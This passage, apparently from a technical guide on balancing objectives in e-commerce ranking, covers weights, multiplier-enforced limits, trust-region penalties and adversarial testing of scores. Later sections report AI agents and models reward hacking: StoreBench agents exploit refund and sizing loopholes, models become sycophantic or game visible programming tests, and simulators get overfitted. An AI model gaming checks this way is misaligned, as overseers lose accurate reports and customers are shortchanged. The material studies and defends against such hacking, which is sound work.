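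The number of users who stayed was too noisy to learn from. Its estimates allowed for an increase of up to 300 per cent, which no change in ranking could plausibly achieve. The researchers instead used a "learnt reward", a combined metric designed to agree with the company's long-term goal in past A/B tests while detecting smaller changes.

They tested the new weights on two video platforms for two weeks each. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for the changes.

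| | First platform (6.4 million users) | Second platform (10 million users) |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Users returning the next day | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |

On the second platform, all three measures improved. On the first, the learnt reward rose without a detectable change in how many users came back. The effect on returning users may have been too small to measure, or the new weights may have raised the reward without advancing the long-term goal it was meant to track. The method assumes without proof that the reward still tracks that goal once an optimiser is maximising it, and that the goal itself, retention or growth, is good for the business and its users.

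Zhang and colleagues went further at Taobao by choosing new weights for every request. Their system, DCEO, trains two main models together, an actor and a critic. The actor uses the customer's profile and query to set weights for the 17 predictions, then combines the weighted predictions into one score per item. The critic predicts the customer's GMV over the next four days from the customer's characteristics and the average score of the items displayed.

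During training, the system increases that average by 5 per cent, gets a new prediction from the critic, and adjusts the actor to maximise the predicted gain in GMV. Only the actor runs on the live site. The ranker adds the actor's score to the existing hand-tuned formula as one more term, without changing the old weights.

In offline tests, a score combining all 17 predictions worked better than one built from predicted GMV alone. A 5 per cent increase in the combined score raised the critic's estimate by 5.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for the GMV score. In the 41-day live test, clicks and GMV each rose by 0.36 per cent and purchases by 0.12 per cent, so the average purchase was worth about 0.24 per cent more. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these changes.

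When the researchers changed the goal from one day's GMV to four days' GMV, the average learned weight on predicted clicks rose from 0.331 to 0.404. They suggest that clicks are a sign of exploration, which leads to purchases on later days. This is some support for including clicks in the score, but the weights apply to rescaled predictions, so they don't give a value in dollars per click.

DCEO relies on the critic estimating cause and effect correctly. The critic's estimates, like Amazon's estimates of later spending, come from customer records, so differences between customers that the records don't show can bias them. The live test shows that the whole system raised GMV, but not that the critic's estimates are accurate.

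The actor also cannot account for margin, because the 17 predictions cover only clicks, cart additions, purchases and transaction value. A retailer that wanted the actor to avoid losses would have to add a prediction of margin. Zhang and colleagues say that choosing the objective needs human oversight.

### When one term drowns out the others

Even with sensible weights, a training method may optimise only one term of the score. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method for training language models. GRPO generates several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and trains the model to favour those that score above the group's average. A shop could use the same approach to compare several rankings for one query.

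When there are several rewards, GRPO adds them and divides by the standard deviation of the total, so the reward that varies most has the most influence on training. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98. MO-GRPO divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them, which makes both correlations about 0.71.

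The researchers trained language models to translate from English, rewarding both accuracy and readability. One model trained with GRPO got a high readability score for Japanese by writing simple English. When it translated into Chinese, 68.7 per cent of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7 per cent before training. With MO-GRPO, the figure was 5.6 per cent.

Adding a penalty for text in the wrong language cut the figure even more, to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with MO-GRPO. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the original model's 71.5 per cent of the time, and those of the MO-GRPO-trained model 74.0 per cent of the time. Most of the harm therefore came from not having this penalty, which balancing the other two terms had only partly made up for.

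Balancing rewards can also leave them almost unchanged. In a test with two conflicting rewards, one for answer quality and one for keeping to a target length, MO-GRPO left both close to their starting values.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that treating objectives equally is a poor fit when some matter more than others. They relied on automatic judges instead of people and did not test real tasks with three or more objectives.

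For a shop, the greater danger is that normalising discards the exchange rates. Suppose the method compares one ranking that sells the litter with another that sells the cat food. After normalising, the litter gets +1 for revenue, −1 for margin and +1 for the strategic flag, and the cat food gets the opposite scores. The litter wins by the same amount whether it loses $2 or $35 a bag, and changing β doesn't alter this.

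Normalising is most useful when a term varies a lot because of noise. In one of the researchers' simulations, three rewards reflected the same underlying value with very different amounts of noise, and MO-GRPO learned faster than GRPO. Revenue is noisy because a single expensive purchase can outweigh many sessions. But a shop that has converted its terms into dollars can reduce the noise by averaging over more sessions, which leaves the exchange rates unchanged.

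## Setting limits beside the weights

In the litter and cat food example, no fixed weight on margin could hold a mixture of the two, because the optimiser switched completely from one to the other at β = 0.6. A shop that wants a mixture can instead set a limit and let the optimiser maximise the score within it:

maximise the score, subject to an average margin of at least $1 per sale.

If a share q of sales is litter, the average margin is 3 − 5q dollars, so this limit caps litter at 40 per cent of sales. With the default weights, a litter sale adds one point more to the score than a cat food sale, so the optimiser raises litter's share to the cap. The score is then 12.6 per sale, compared with 13.2 for litter alone, and the average margin rises from −$2 to $1.

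Cat food alone would earn $3, so the mixture makes sense only if the shop has a reason to keep selling litter.

### How a multiplier enforces a limit

With two products, the answer takes one line of algebra. With thousands, a program has to search for it, usually with a Lagrange multiplier. This is an extra weight, λ, on the amount by which the ranking beats the limit:

score + λ × (average margin − 1).

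A ranking that misses the floor loses points, and a higher λ makes it lose more. In the example, the total per sale is

12.2 + 2λ + q(1 − 5λ),

so the optimiser prefers litter when λ is below 0.2 and cat food when λ is above it. The multiplier adds to the existing margin weight of 0.4, so at 0.2 the effective weight is 0.6.

Prytula, in *Multi-Objective RL and Fairness at Scale*, gives the standard procedure for finding λ:

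1. Start with λ at zero and let the optimiser improve the ranking.
2. Measure the average margin and subtract the floor.
3. Multiply the difference by a small step size and subtract the result from λ, which may not go below zero. A shortfall therefore raises λ, and a surplus lowers it.
4. Improve the ranking again with the new λ, and repeat.

The next table follows the example with a step size of 0.03.

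| Round | λ | Effective margin weight | Product displayed | Margin minus floor | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.40 | Litter | −$3 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.49 | Litter | −$3 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.58 | Litter | −$3 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.67 | Cat food | $2 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.61 | Cat food | $2 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.15 | 0.55 | Litter | −$3 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.64 | Cat food | $2 | 0.18 |
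| 8 | 0.18 | 0.58 | Litter | −$3 | 0.27 |

Rounds 4 to 8 then repeat. Two of every five rounds display litter, which is the 40 per cent the limit allows, and the margin averages exactly $1. With smaller steps, λ settles closer to 0.2.

The mixture arises because λ keeps changing. If the shop kept the ranking from round 8, it would display only litter. To preserve the mixture, it has to keep updating the multiplier or display the two products at random in the right proportions. Prytula notes in *Convex Optimization for Constrained MDPs* that the best policy under a limit may have to be random even when the best policy without one is not.

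The final value of λ also shows how much score the shop loses for each extra dollar of margin. Raising the floor from $1 to $2 would cut litter to 20 per cent of sales and lower the score by 0.2 points, to 12.4. One point equals $1 of revenue, so managers should raise the floor if they are willing to give up the equivalent of 20 cents of revenue for each extra dollar of profit.

In theory, multipliers can find the best ranking within the limits whenever some ranking satisfies every limit by some margin. This condition, called Slater's condition, is sufficient but not always necessary. A shop can often confirm that it holds by checking whether the current ranking satisfies every limit by some margin. If the floor were $4, even cat food would fall $1 short in every round, and λ would grow without end. Prytula lists multipliers that keep growing among the signs of a limit that no ranking can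 meet. He also suggests changing λ about a tenth as fast as the ranking policy, so that a few unusual sessions do not change it too much.

### Choosing what to limit

A limit on average margin is only one option, and each kind treats planned loss leaders differently.

| Limit | Example | Allows a planned loss leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor for each product | No product that loses money | No |
| Floor on the average | At least $1 of margin per sale overall | Yes, if other sales cover the loss |
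| Cap per page | At most two strategic products in ten | Yes |
| Minimum relevance | Average relevance of at least 0.7 | Yes |
| Loss budget | At most $400 of losses per thousand sales | Yes, until the budget runs out |

An optimiser can satisfy any of them and still defeat its purpose.

A margin floor for each product is the easiest limit to enforce, because the shop can remove products below it before ranking. It would end the litter losses at once. But it would also remove litter that loses $2 and causes $6 of later margin, a net gain of $4 compared with the cat food's $3. A $14 product that earns one cent would still pass. It scores 14.0 against the cat food's 12.2, so the optimiser would promote it and the shop would earn one cent instead of $3.

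A margin floor expressed as a percentage can also bar one rule while allowing another that is no more profitable. An exercise in *Robustness to Drift and Guardrails* bars any boosting rule with a margin below 15 per cent of sales. This floor excludes a rule that sells $45 products at a 10 per cent margin to 8 per cent of customers, which earns 36 cents per search. It allows another that, after a change in customers' behaviour, sells $60 products at a 30 per cent margin to 2 per cent of customers and also earns 36 cents per search.

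A floor on the average margin lets profitable sales offset needless losses. Suppose a supplier's discount raises the margin on cat food from $3 to $5. Litter still has the higher score, 13.2 to 13.0, and the limit now allows it to make up 57 per cent of sales instead of 40. The optimiser therefore sells more litter, and the average margin stays at $1. With the old sales mix, the discount would have earned the shop an extra $1,200 per thousand sales. Separate floors for each category would prevent profits on cat food from offsetting losses on litter.

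A cap on the number of strategic products per page still lets the optimiser put them in the top positions. In Prytula's illustrative figures for attention, the top two of ten positions receive about 48 per cent of customers' views, so two strategic products could get nearly half of the attention without exceeding a cap of two. Capping their share of expected views would be more effective. A cap on "very cheap" items has a similar weakness at its threshold, because a limit on products under $3 would still allow a page full of products priced at exactly $3.

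A minimum average relevance can still allow an irrelevant product. Nine products with a relevance of 0.75 and one with 0.25 average 0.70, so the page would meet a minimum average of 0.70 even if the irrelevant product came first. A minimum for each product prevents this, but a search for dog toys could still return a page of only cheap ones, since they are all relevant.

Unlike a floor on average margin, a loss budget doesn't grow when other products make a profit. The optimiser will still spend it on whatever raises the score most. Suppose one brand of litter loses $2 a bag but brings in $6 of later margin from return visits, while another at the same price loses 50 cents and brings in none. Both earn the same strategic bonus on each bag. A $400 budget covers 200 bags of the first or 800 of the second, and the optimiser chooses the second because that earns more bonuses. The budget limits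 the immediate loss to $400, but the shop gets no return visits in exchange.

Limits can also have the same faults as a weighted score. *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) describes a check that requires a new policy to keep at least 97 per cent of the value it provides to advertisers, measured as clicks plus ten times conversions. A policy that raised clicks from 1,000 to 1,250 and halved conversions from 50 to 25 would pass, because both totals are 1,500. Separate minimums for clicks and conversions would catch it.

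For the litter problem, a sensible combination would be a floor of zero for every product except a short list of approved loss leaders, each with its own loss budget. The optimiser could then lose money only on products someone had chosen, and could not move one product's budget to another.

The shop should also decide which limits must hold on every page. An average margin can only be measured over many sales, so a multiplier suits it. The program can check product floors and page caps before it displays anything. Prytula recommends multipliers during training to find the best ranking within the limits, and separate hard checks on the live site in case the trained ranking breaks a limit.

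### Limits in live systems

Several large platforms have reported results from constrained ranking since 2025. The classifieds site Avito wanted more revenue from paid promotions without worse search results, which gave it an incentive like that of a shop promoting loss-making products. *Fast and Feasible* (Shirokovskikh, Soboleva and colleagues, 2026) describes how Avito reordered results to maximise revenue under seven limits. Two concerned the relevance of the whole list, one concerned the relevance of the top five results, and the others covered fraud, sellers with low reputations, private sellers and prepaid promotions.

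Each limit required the new order to do at least as well as the existing one for that query, so the existing order always met the limits. The relevance limit for the top five matters because position weights in the whole-list totals fall by only 3 per cent per place. In a list of 50, the top five account for 18 per cent of the weight, so without their own limit the optimiser could make them less relevant and compensate by making lower positions more relevant.

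An exact solver took about 0.6 seconds to rank 50 items, but the site allowed only 0.05 seconds. The researchers therefore used a faster method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items. It favours swaps that raise revenue while the ranking meets all the limits, and if the ranking breaks a limit, it makes swaps to meet that limit again. On 27,000 past queries, the exact solution would have raised revenue by 4.1 per cent and the faster method by 2.6 per cent.

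In a 14-day live test covering 56 million queries, revenue from pay-per-click promotions rose by 2.0 per cent (±0.4). Shirokovskikh and colleagues report that the limits held, but these apply to predicted relevance and quality. They do not report whether people came back as often, and pay-per-click revenue can rise when search gets worse, as it did when Bing returned faulty results.

With fixed weights, an unrelated change, such as a new prediction model, can also push a metric below its minimum. YouTube's system deals with this by regularly searching for the smallest adjustments to the ranking formula that meet every minimum (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *ACT*). For a small share of requests, it shows random pairs of videos in prominent positions and records how people respond. It then calculates which video in each pair would rank higher under each candidate set of weights, and how that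 would affect each metric.

These estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the actual changes in 100 past A/B tests. The researchers also tested a version of the ranker that they knew would reduce one metric. The metric fell by 13.40 per cent with a fixed weight and by 2.25 per cent with automatic adjustment. The smaller fall still breached the limit, and was almost three times the 0.8 per cent change that routine retraining usually causes.

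Spotify applies a multiplier within a single list of recommendations. *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (Moor, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks one item at a time and adds a bonus for items that count towards a target. Suppose a list of ten tracks should include at least three by new artists, or 0.3 per position. With a step size of 1, each track by an established artist raises the bonus for new artists by 35 per cent, and each track by a new artist halves it. In a large live test, the method improved the secondary goals by 1.8 per cent without reducing user satisfaction.

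The Chinese video platform Bilibili uses hard limits instead. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that allows at most two adverts per list, with a minimum distance between them. It discards lists that break the rules before scoring the rest. In a 14-day test, advertising revenue per thousand impressions rose by 6.8 per cent and session length by 3.2 per cent, and every list complied.

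The design guarantees full compliance, so compliance does not show that two adverts is the right number. The paper is also unfinished in places, with placeholders instead of figures in its tables of public benchmark results.

*Let the Agent Steer* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the shopping platform Shopee that automatically adjusts penalties between rounds.

These limits cover only harms that someone had thought to measure. *Correlated Proxies* makes a similar objection to constrained learning in general, arguing that it moves the difficulty from writing a good reward to writing good constraints.

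### Staying close to a trusted ranking

A shop can guard against harms it has not foreseen by limiting how far the new ranking departs from one it trusts. The theory in *Correlated Proxies*, by Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, explains why this helps. People choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want in familiar situations. An optimiser also searches for high scores in situations that were rare before, where the correlation may not hold.

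Their traffic example uses average speed as a proxy for short journeys. With ordinary drivers, higher speeds mean shorter journeys. A program that controlled some of the cars raised the average by blocking the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so their behaviour had not revealed the flaw in the proxy.

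The researchers prove a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [score gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the trusted policy and measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The correlation between the score and the true reward under the trusted policy is r, which must be positive. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how differently the two policies behave. For each combination of situation and action, the square of its frequency under the new policy is divided by its frequency under the trusted one, and χ² is the sum of these ratios minus 1.

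Suppose a trusted ranking gives litter 20 per cent of displays and a new one gives it 40 per cent, with nothing else changed. Then χ² is 0.4²/0.2 + 0.6²/0.8 − 1, or 0.25. If r is 0.8, the square root in the formula is 0.3. A score gain of 0.4 standard deviations then guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. With a score gain of 0.2, the bound would be −0.125, so a true gain would not be guaranteed.

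To use the formula, a shop would have to estimate r with a better measure than the score, such as margin over six months. The guarantee also fails if the new ranking does anything the trusted ranking never did, because the calculation would then divide by zero.

In practice, the program takes the score and subtracts a penalty for distance. Laidlaw and his co-authors tested such penalties in five settings, including simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment for diabetes. The next table gives the true reward in those three simulations, and numbers closer to zero are better. The penalised results use the best-performing type and strength of penalty.

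| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy optimised without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy optimised with a penalty | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |
| **Share of possible gain achieved** | **84%** | **21%** | **86%** |

In all three simulations, optimising without a penalty did much worse than the trusted policy, while optimising with one did better. The last row shows how much of the possible improvement the penalised policy missed, taking the policy trained on the true reward as the best possible. It missed little in traffic and diabetes, but almost four fifths in the pandemic simulation.

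These results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used the true reward to pick the best penalties, which a shop could not do. The five settings also did not include a shop.

How distance was measured also mattered. Language model training usually penalises differences in the actions a policy takes in each situation. In the diabetes simulation, a policy could give only slightly less insulin each time and still end up with patients far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in actions produced no improvement over the trusted policy there, and the best result was −73.4. The penalties in the table also count how often each situation arises. A shop has the same problem if small changes to each page gradually affect which customers return, because comparing pages alone would miss the change in customers.

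Staying close to the trusted ranking also preserves its faults. If it already displays too much litter, the penalty makes the optimiser less likely to remove it. And if customers' behaviour changes, a ranking that cannot move far cannot adapt. The exercises in *Robustness to Drift and Guardrails* illustrate this with a ban on switching between boosting rules. The expected reward drops from 0.85 to 0.72, about 15 per cent, partly because the learner cannot move to the rule that works best after the change. The figures are illustrative, and a total ban on switching is an extreme case.

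A looser approach compares results instead of behaviour. *LWGR* (2026), a method for training recommenders, uses a multiplier to discourage a new model from doing worse than a reference model. This leaves more room for improvement, but it protects only what the comparison measures.

Whichever comparison the shop uses, it should keep the trusted ranking fixed, or at least occasionally compare against an old one. If each release may lose 3 per cent of some measure relative to the one before, ten releases can all pass and still lose 26 per cent in total.

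## Testing the objective with an optimiser that tries to exploit it

Weights and limits protect a shop against problems that somebody foresaw. To find other problems before customers do, the shop can run an optimiser against the score in a simulator, where a bad ranking does no harm. The optimiser searches for rankings that score well but serve the business badly, whereas ordinary training searches for any ranking that scores well.

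### A procedure to run before launch

1. Maximise each term of the score alone and look at the resulting pages.
2. Plant test products whose correct order the shop already knows, such as a strategic product that loses money or a cheap one that attracts clicks but few buyers.
3. Let a strong search attack the whole score in a simulator.
4. Close each exploit, and keep it as an automatic test that runs whenever the score, the weights or the optimiser changes.

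To test a term alone, the shop sets the other weights to zero, runs the optimiser and has somebody look at the pages for a few dozen common searches. With Prytula's formula, the strategic term would probably fill the page with small bags of litter, and the click term with cheap or flashy items. Under the full score, the other terms may keep these products from ranking high at today's prices, but a supplier's discount or a change of weights could raise them.

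*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on a language model that recommends beauty products from Amazon. The reward was the score that an older recommendation model gave each product for each customer. The researchers split that score into the product's average across all customers and the individual customer's difference from that average, then trained the language model on each part separately.

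| Training reward | Different products ranked first for 15,750 customers | Customers whose next product was in their top ten |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1,317 | 8.5% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% |
| Product's average only | 32 | 3.2% |
| Customer's difference only | 1,830 | 8.1% |

Training on the full score hardly changed accuracy, so an accuracy check would have missed that the model was recommending fewer and fewer products. Inspecting the older model would not have revealed this either, because it put 3,407 different products first when Li and colleagues used it to rank products directly. The narrowing appeared only when another model learned to maximise the older model's score, and training on the average alone showed which part of the score contributed to it.

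Planted products test the score against known answers. They exist only in the simulator, so no customer sees them. The next table applies the default weights to four pairs from the earlier examples.

| Planted product | Compared with | Scores | Correct order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 litter that loses $2 and brings no return visits | $11 cat food that earns $3 | 13.2 and 12.2 | Cat food first | Fail |
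| The same litter, but each sale causes $6 of later margin | The same cat food | 13.2 and 12.2 | Litter first | Pass |
| Four 5 kg bags of litter | One 20 kg bag with the same total price and loss | 30.4 and 24.4 | Equal | Fail |
| $2 item, where one click in a thousand leads to a purchase | $15 item, where one click in two hundred does | 51 and 44 per thousand displays | $15 item first | Fail |

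The second pair passes only by luck, because both kinds of litter get the same score. A single strategic bonus can't put one above the cat food and the other below it, so the shop needs a separate bonus for each product. Including a product that deserves promotion also guards against overcorrection, because a shop that tested only bad litter could pass every test by banning all litter.

The shop can also plant a product and increase its loss until the product drops out of first place. By the break-even arithmetic, the cat food should overtake the litter once the litter loses more than $4.50 a bag. If the litter still ranks first with a loss of $6, something other than the weights is keeping it there, perhaps an inflated sales prediction or a boost that is too large.

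An attack on the whole score may miss hacks if it only maximises that score, because the optimiser may settle on a harmless ranking and never find the harmful ones. A more direct attack searches the rankings that score higher than the trusted one for the ranking with the lowest value on an outside measure, such as total margin over six simulated months. If that ranking scores lower on that measure than the trusted one, the search has found a hack as Skalse and colleagues define it.

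### A simulated shop and its catalogue of exploits

Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, attacked and repaired a weighted score in this way. They built a simulated online clothing shop on real commerce software, with 18 months of past orders and a market of 40 suppliers. Language-model agents run the shop for 30 to 365 simulated days, setting prices, buying stock, shipping orders and refunding returns. The agents have a limited number of operations in each time window, usually 12 simulated hours.

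The agents do not rank search results, so the exploits they find are not ranking exploits. But their score has the same form as a shop's ranking score:

R = 0.7 × business + 0.2 × reliability + 0.1 × continuity

The business term measures growth in the shop's net assets. It is zero for a shop that grows no faster than one whose operator never acts, and it cannot exceed 1. Reliability is the average of the on-time shipping rate and the return-handling rate. Continuity is the share of time windows that the agent attended. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model in the main tests, averaged 0.614 for business, 0.852 for reliability and 1 for continuity, which gives a score of 0.70.

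Before they hardened the score, Raghuvanshi and colleagues audited 756 trials and searched the code for loopholes. They catalogued seven exploits, as well as two bugs that penalised honest behaviour.

| Fault | Effect before the fix | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Quitting early | An agent that left after 5 of 60 windows got full continuity credit | Divide by all the windows in the task |
| Leaving orders to the platform | Overdue orders that the platform shipped automatically did not lower the on-time rate | Count them against the rate |
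| Cancelling at the end | Ending the episode cancelled open orders without fines | Enforce every obligation that falls due before the end |
| Republishing | Relisting a withdrawn product avoided the listing fee and the limit on listings | Apply both, whichever tool the agent uses |
| Phantom sizes | Cheap sizes that were out of stock attracted demand for expensive ones | Use only the prices of sizes in stock |
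| Partial refunds | A refund of 80 cents on the dollar earned full credit | Give credit in proportion to the refund |
| Early refunds | Refunding a sale before its payment arrived created spendable cash | Deduct the refund from the pending payment |
| Refunds in instalments (bug) | Instalments that repaid the customer in full did not resolve the return | Add the instalments together |
| Fractions of a cent (bug) | Rounding up made the payment provider refuse full refunds | Round down to the cent |

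The phantom-size exploit worked because simulated demand depended on the median price of a product's sizes, including those out of stock. Suppose a shirt has one size in stock at $60, and the agent adds an out-of-stock size at $10. The median falls to $35, so the shirt attracts as much demand as a $35 shirt while every buyer pays $60. A ranking score could have the same fault if it predicted purchases from a product's lowest price even when the cheapest size was out of stock.

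With partial refunds, a customer who returned a $50 shirt received $40, and the agent kept $10 without losing reliability credit. Cancelling orders at the end also has a counterpart in ranking. If a score covers only the first two weeks after a sale, an optimiser can promote products that customers tend to return in the third week.

Giving profit the largest weight did not prevent exploits. Five of the seven saved or created simulated money, which raised the business term itself. The other two, quitting early and leaving orders to the platform, affected only the smaller terms. A shop should test its margin figure as thoroughly as its click count, and check that the margin accounts for returns, fees and advertising costs.

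The trial records alone would not have shown how serious each loophole was. Agents escaped at least five obligations when the episode ended in 478 of the 756 trials, but walked away early in only 16. Raghuvanshi and colleagues closed both loopholes because they wanted a score that no optimiser could benefit from exploiting, whether or not current models did so.

The two bugs mattered because they made honest behaviour less rewarding. Across 496 trials, 4,965 returns stayed open because the system ignored refunds paid in instalments. The rounding bug blocked full refunds but allowed smaller ones, so a learning agent would have learned to underpay customers. The equivalent in a ranking score would be a data error that failed to record sales of a good product, so the optimiser would promote a worse one.

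### Keeping exploits closed

Each catalogue entry has an automatic test, which runs whenever the code changes. Raghuvanshi and colleagues also wrote a policy that tries every known exploit, and they run it each time they recalibrate the score. The table compares the exploit policy's average score after the fixes with those of the other scripted policies.

| Scripted policy | Average score |
|---|---|
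| Does nothing and does not attend | 0.00 |
| **Tries every known exploit** | **0.04** |
| Attends but never acts | 0.10 |
| Ships everything without making other decisions | 0.46 |
| Follows a checklist | 0.64 |
| Uses simple rules to decide what matters most | 0.76 |

The exploiter now does worse than an operator who attends but never acts, so the known tricks no longer give an advantage when used together. One of them could still raise the score on its own, and a real optimiser would drop the tricks that failed and combine that one with competent management. The separate tests help to detect this. A shop should also add each exploit in turn to its best honest ranking and check that the score does not rise.

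A fix should remove the reason an exploit raises the score. Giving credit in proportion to the refund does this, whereas raising the minimum refund from 80 to 90 per cent would only have moved the best refund for an exploiting optimiser to 90 per cent.

*SAGE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower fix. It trained a language model to rewrite search queries and rewarded it for the quality of the results. Earlier methods had led models to copy the original query, because it already worked well and many sensible rewrites scored lower. *SAGE* subtracted a penalty when the new query was identical to the original and changed the instructions to encourage alternatives. Its best versions produced better results than the original queries on both test datasets. But the penalty applies only to exact copies, so a model could avoid it by changing one unimportant word. Similarly, a shop that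 penalised one brand of litter would have the same problem with the next brand.

StoreBench also checked whether simple searches could find a high score. On one task with a pass mark of 0.72, 300 episodes of random search reached at most 0.21. Another 300 episodes of hill climbing, which makes small changes and keeps those that help, reached 0.40.

They also trained a language model on the environment for 1,080 episodes. Its average score on new tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.373, mainly because it shipped more orders on time and handled more returns. The training improved honest work, which is encouraging. But the trained model scored below the policy that ships everything, so it was a weak test of whether the objective can be exploited.

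Stronger models are a better reason to audit again. On the year-long task, four models scored about 0.97, far above the best scripted policy's 0.76. Good management may explain the gap, but the score alone cannot rule out a new exploit. Because a hack produces a high score, a shop should inspect its highest-scoring simulated rankings first.

### Training one model to exploit and another to detect

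A catalogue depends on people recognising each exploit. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) automated part of that work for language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, such as preferring long answers, and the language model can learn to exploit them during training.

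The method trains two models while keeping the reward model fixed. The Hacker is trained to write answers that earn a high reward and avoid detection. The Auditor estimates the probability that an answer is genuinely good from the reward model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes before it produces a score.

The Auditor needs examples of good and bad answers. The good ones are answers that people preferred, which the researchers also checked against measures of the task itself. The bad ones come from the Hacker, and the method selects those that earn more reward than the preferred answer but differ from the rejected answer in an unusual way. It also keeps old exploits that the Auditor missed and trains the Auditor on them again, much as a shop keeps its catalogue of tests.

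In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues fix the Auditor and train a new model on the adjusted reward

reward × (Auditor's probability)^γ,

where γ sets how severely doubt reduces the reward. In one comparison of high-scoring answers, the average reward was 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, so the reward could barely separate them. The Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, answers with those averages would keep rewards of about 0.72 and 0.04.

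The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of three models tested. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means passing visible programming tests without solving the general problem.

| | Before reward training | Ordinary reward training | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
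| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Hidden programming tests passed | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the exploitation and kept nearly all of the improvement in useful work. It also did better than retraining the reward model on the same exploits, which suggests that checking each answer has benefits beyond those of a one-time repair. But the model still gamed the programming tests almost five times as often as it did before reward training.

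The Auditor was also much better at detecting exploits like those it had trained on. An Auditor trained on sycophancy detected excessive length fairly well, and vice versa. Transfer to or from programming was weak, with detection scores of 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing. A detector trained on litter might therefore miss a page of clickbait.

A shop can apply parts of the method to ranking by training one optimiser to find high-scoring rankings and a separate detector to tell the good ones from the bad. The detector would need examples of both, which the shop could label with an outside measure such as margin over six months. Known problems such as selling litter at a loss do not need a detector, because the shop already records the margin and can prevent them with a simple limit. A detector is more useful for harms that are hard to write as a rule, such as pages that attract clicks without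 helping anyone.

The Auditor's design applies less well to ranking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it needs access to the internals of a fixed reward model. A weighted sum has no internal activations to read, and those of the models that predict clicks and purchases may not represent return visits or supplier costs. A ranking detector would probably have to use features of the page and its products instead.

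Multiplying the reward by a probability also fails when the score is negative. Suppose a shop scores only margin, so a bag of litter that loses $2 scores −2. If the detector gives the litter a 5 per cent chance of being a good choice and γ is 1, the adjustment raises its score from −2 to −0.1. Subtracting a penalty instead, or leaving negative scores unchanged, would avoid this.

Evidence conflicts on whether it is safe to keep the detector fixed. Beigi and colleagues argue that it is, because their Auditor has already trained against a Hacker that was trying to evade it. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports the opposite result with models that imitate users. A fixed detector rewarded them for sounding natural, and within 75 training steps they reached the maximum reward by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. To fix this, the researchers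 periodically retrain the detector on the models' latest conversations. A ranking detector that had faced only a weak attacker would probably also need periodic retraining.

### When the simulator is wrong

A simulator can mislead a shop in two ways. The optimiser may find a trick that works only on simulated customers, which wastes time and can produce a ranking that fails on the live site. The simulator may also omit the behaviour that makes a real exploit work, so the test misses it, and this error is harder to notice.

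*Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence from ranking that an optimiser can exploit a simulator. It built simulated customers from about 400 million records of Taobao searches, then trained a search engine on them. It reports that a powerful learner could easily overfit the simulator, performing well there and poorly with real customers. The simulator was most accurate for rankings similar to past ones, but those rankings offered little improvement.

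The remedy was to penalise unusual settings. Each setting is a list of numbers that the learner uses to control the ranking, and most past settings had been small. When the overall size of a setting exceeded the usual range, the training program divided the reward by 1 plus the excess. A setting 0.5 above the range therefore lost a third of its reward. In live tests, the search engine trained with this penalty consistently generated more sales than the one trained without it. It also raised revenue by more than 2 per cent compared with conventional learning from past data.

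Like staying close to a trusted ranking, a penalty on unusual settings makes the trained ranking more reliable, but it also keeps an attacker away from unusual rankings that may contain unknown exploits. The shop should apply the penalty when training the ranking it intends to use and remove it when looking for exploits. The shop can then check by hand whether a surprising exploit depends on implausible customers.

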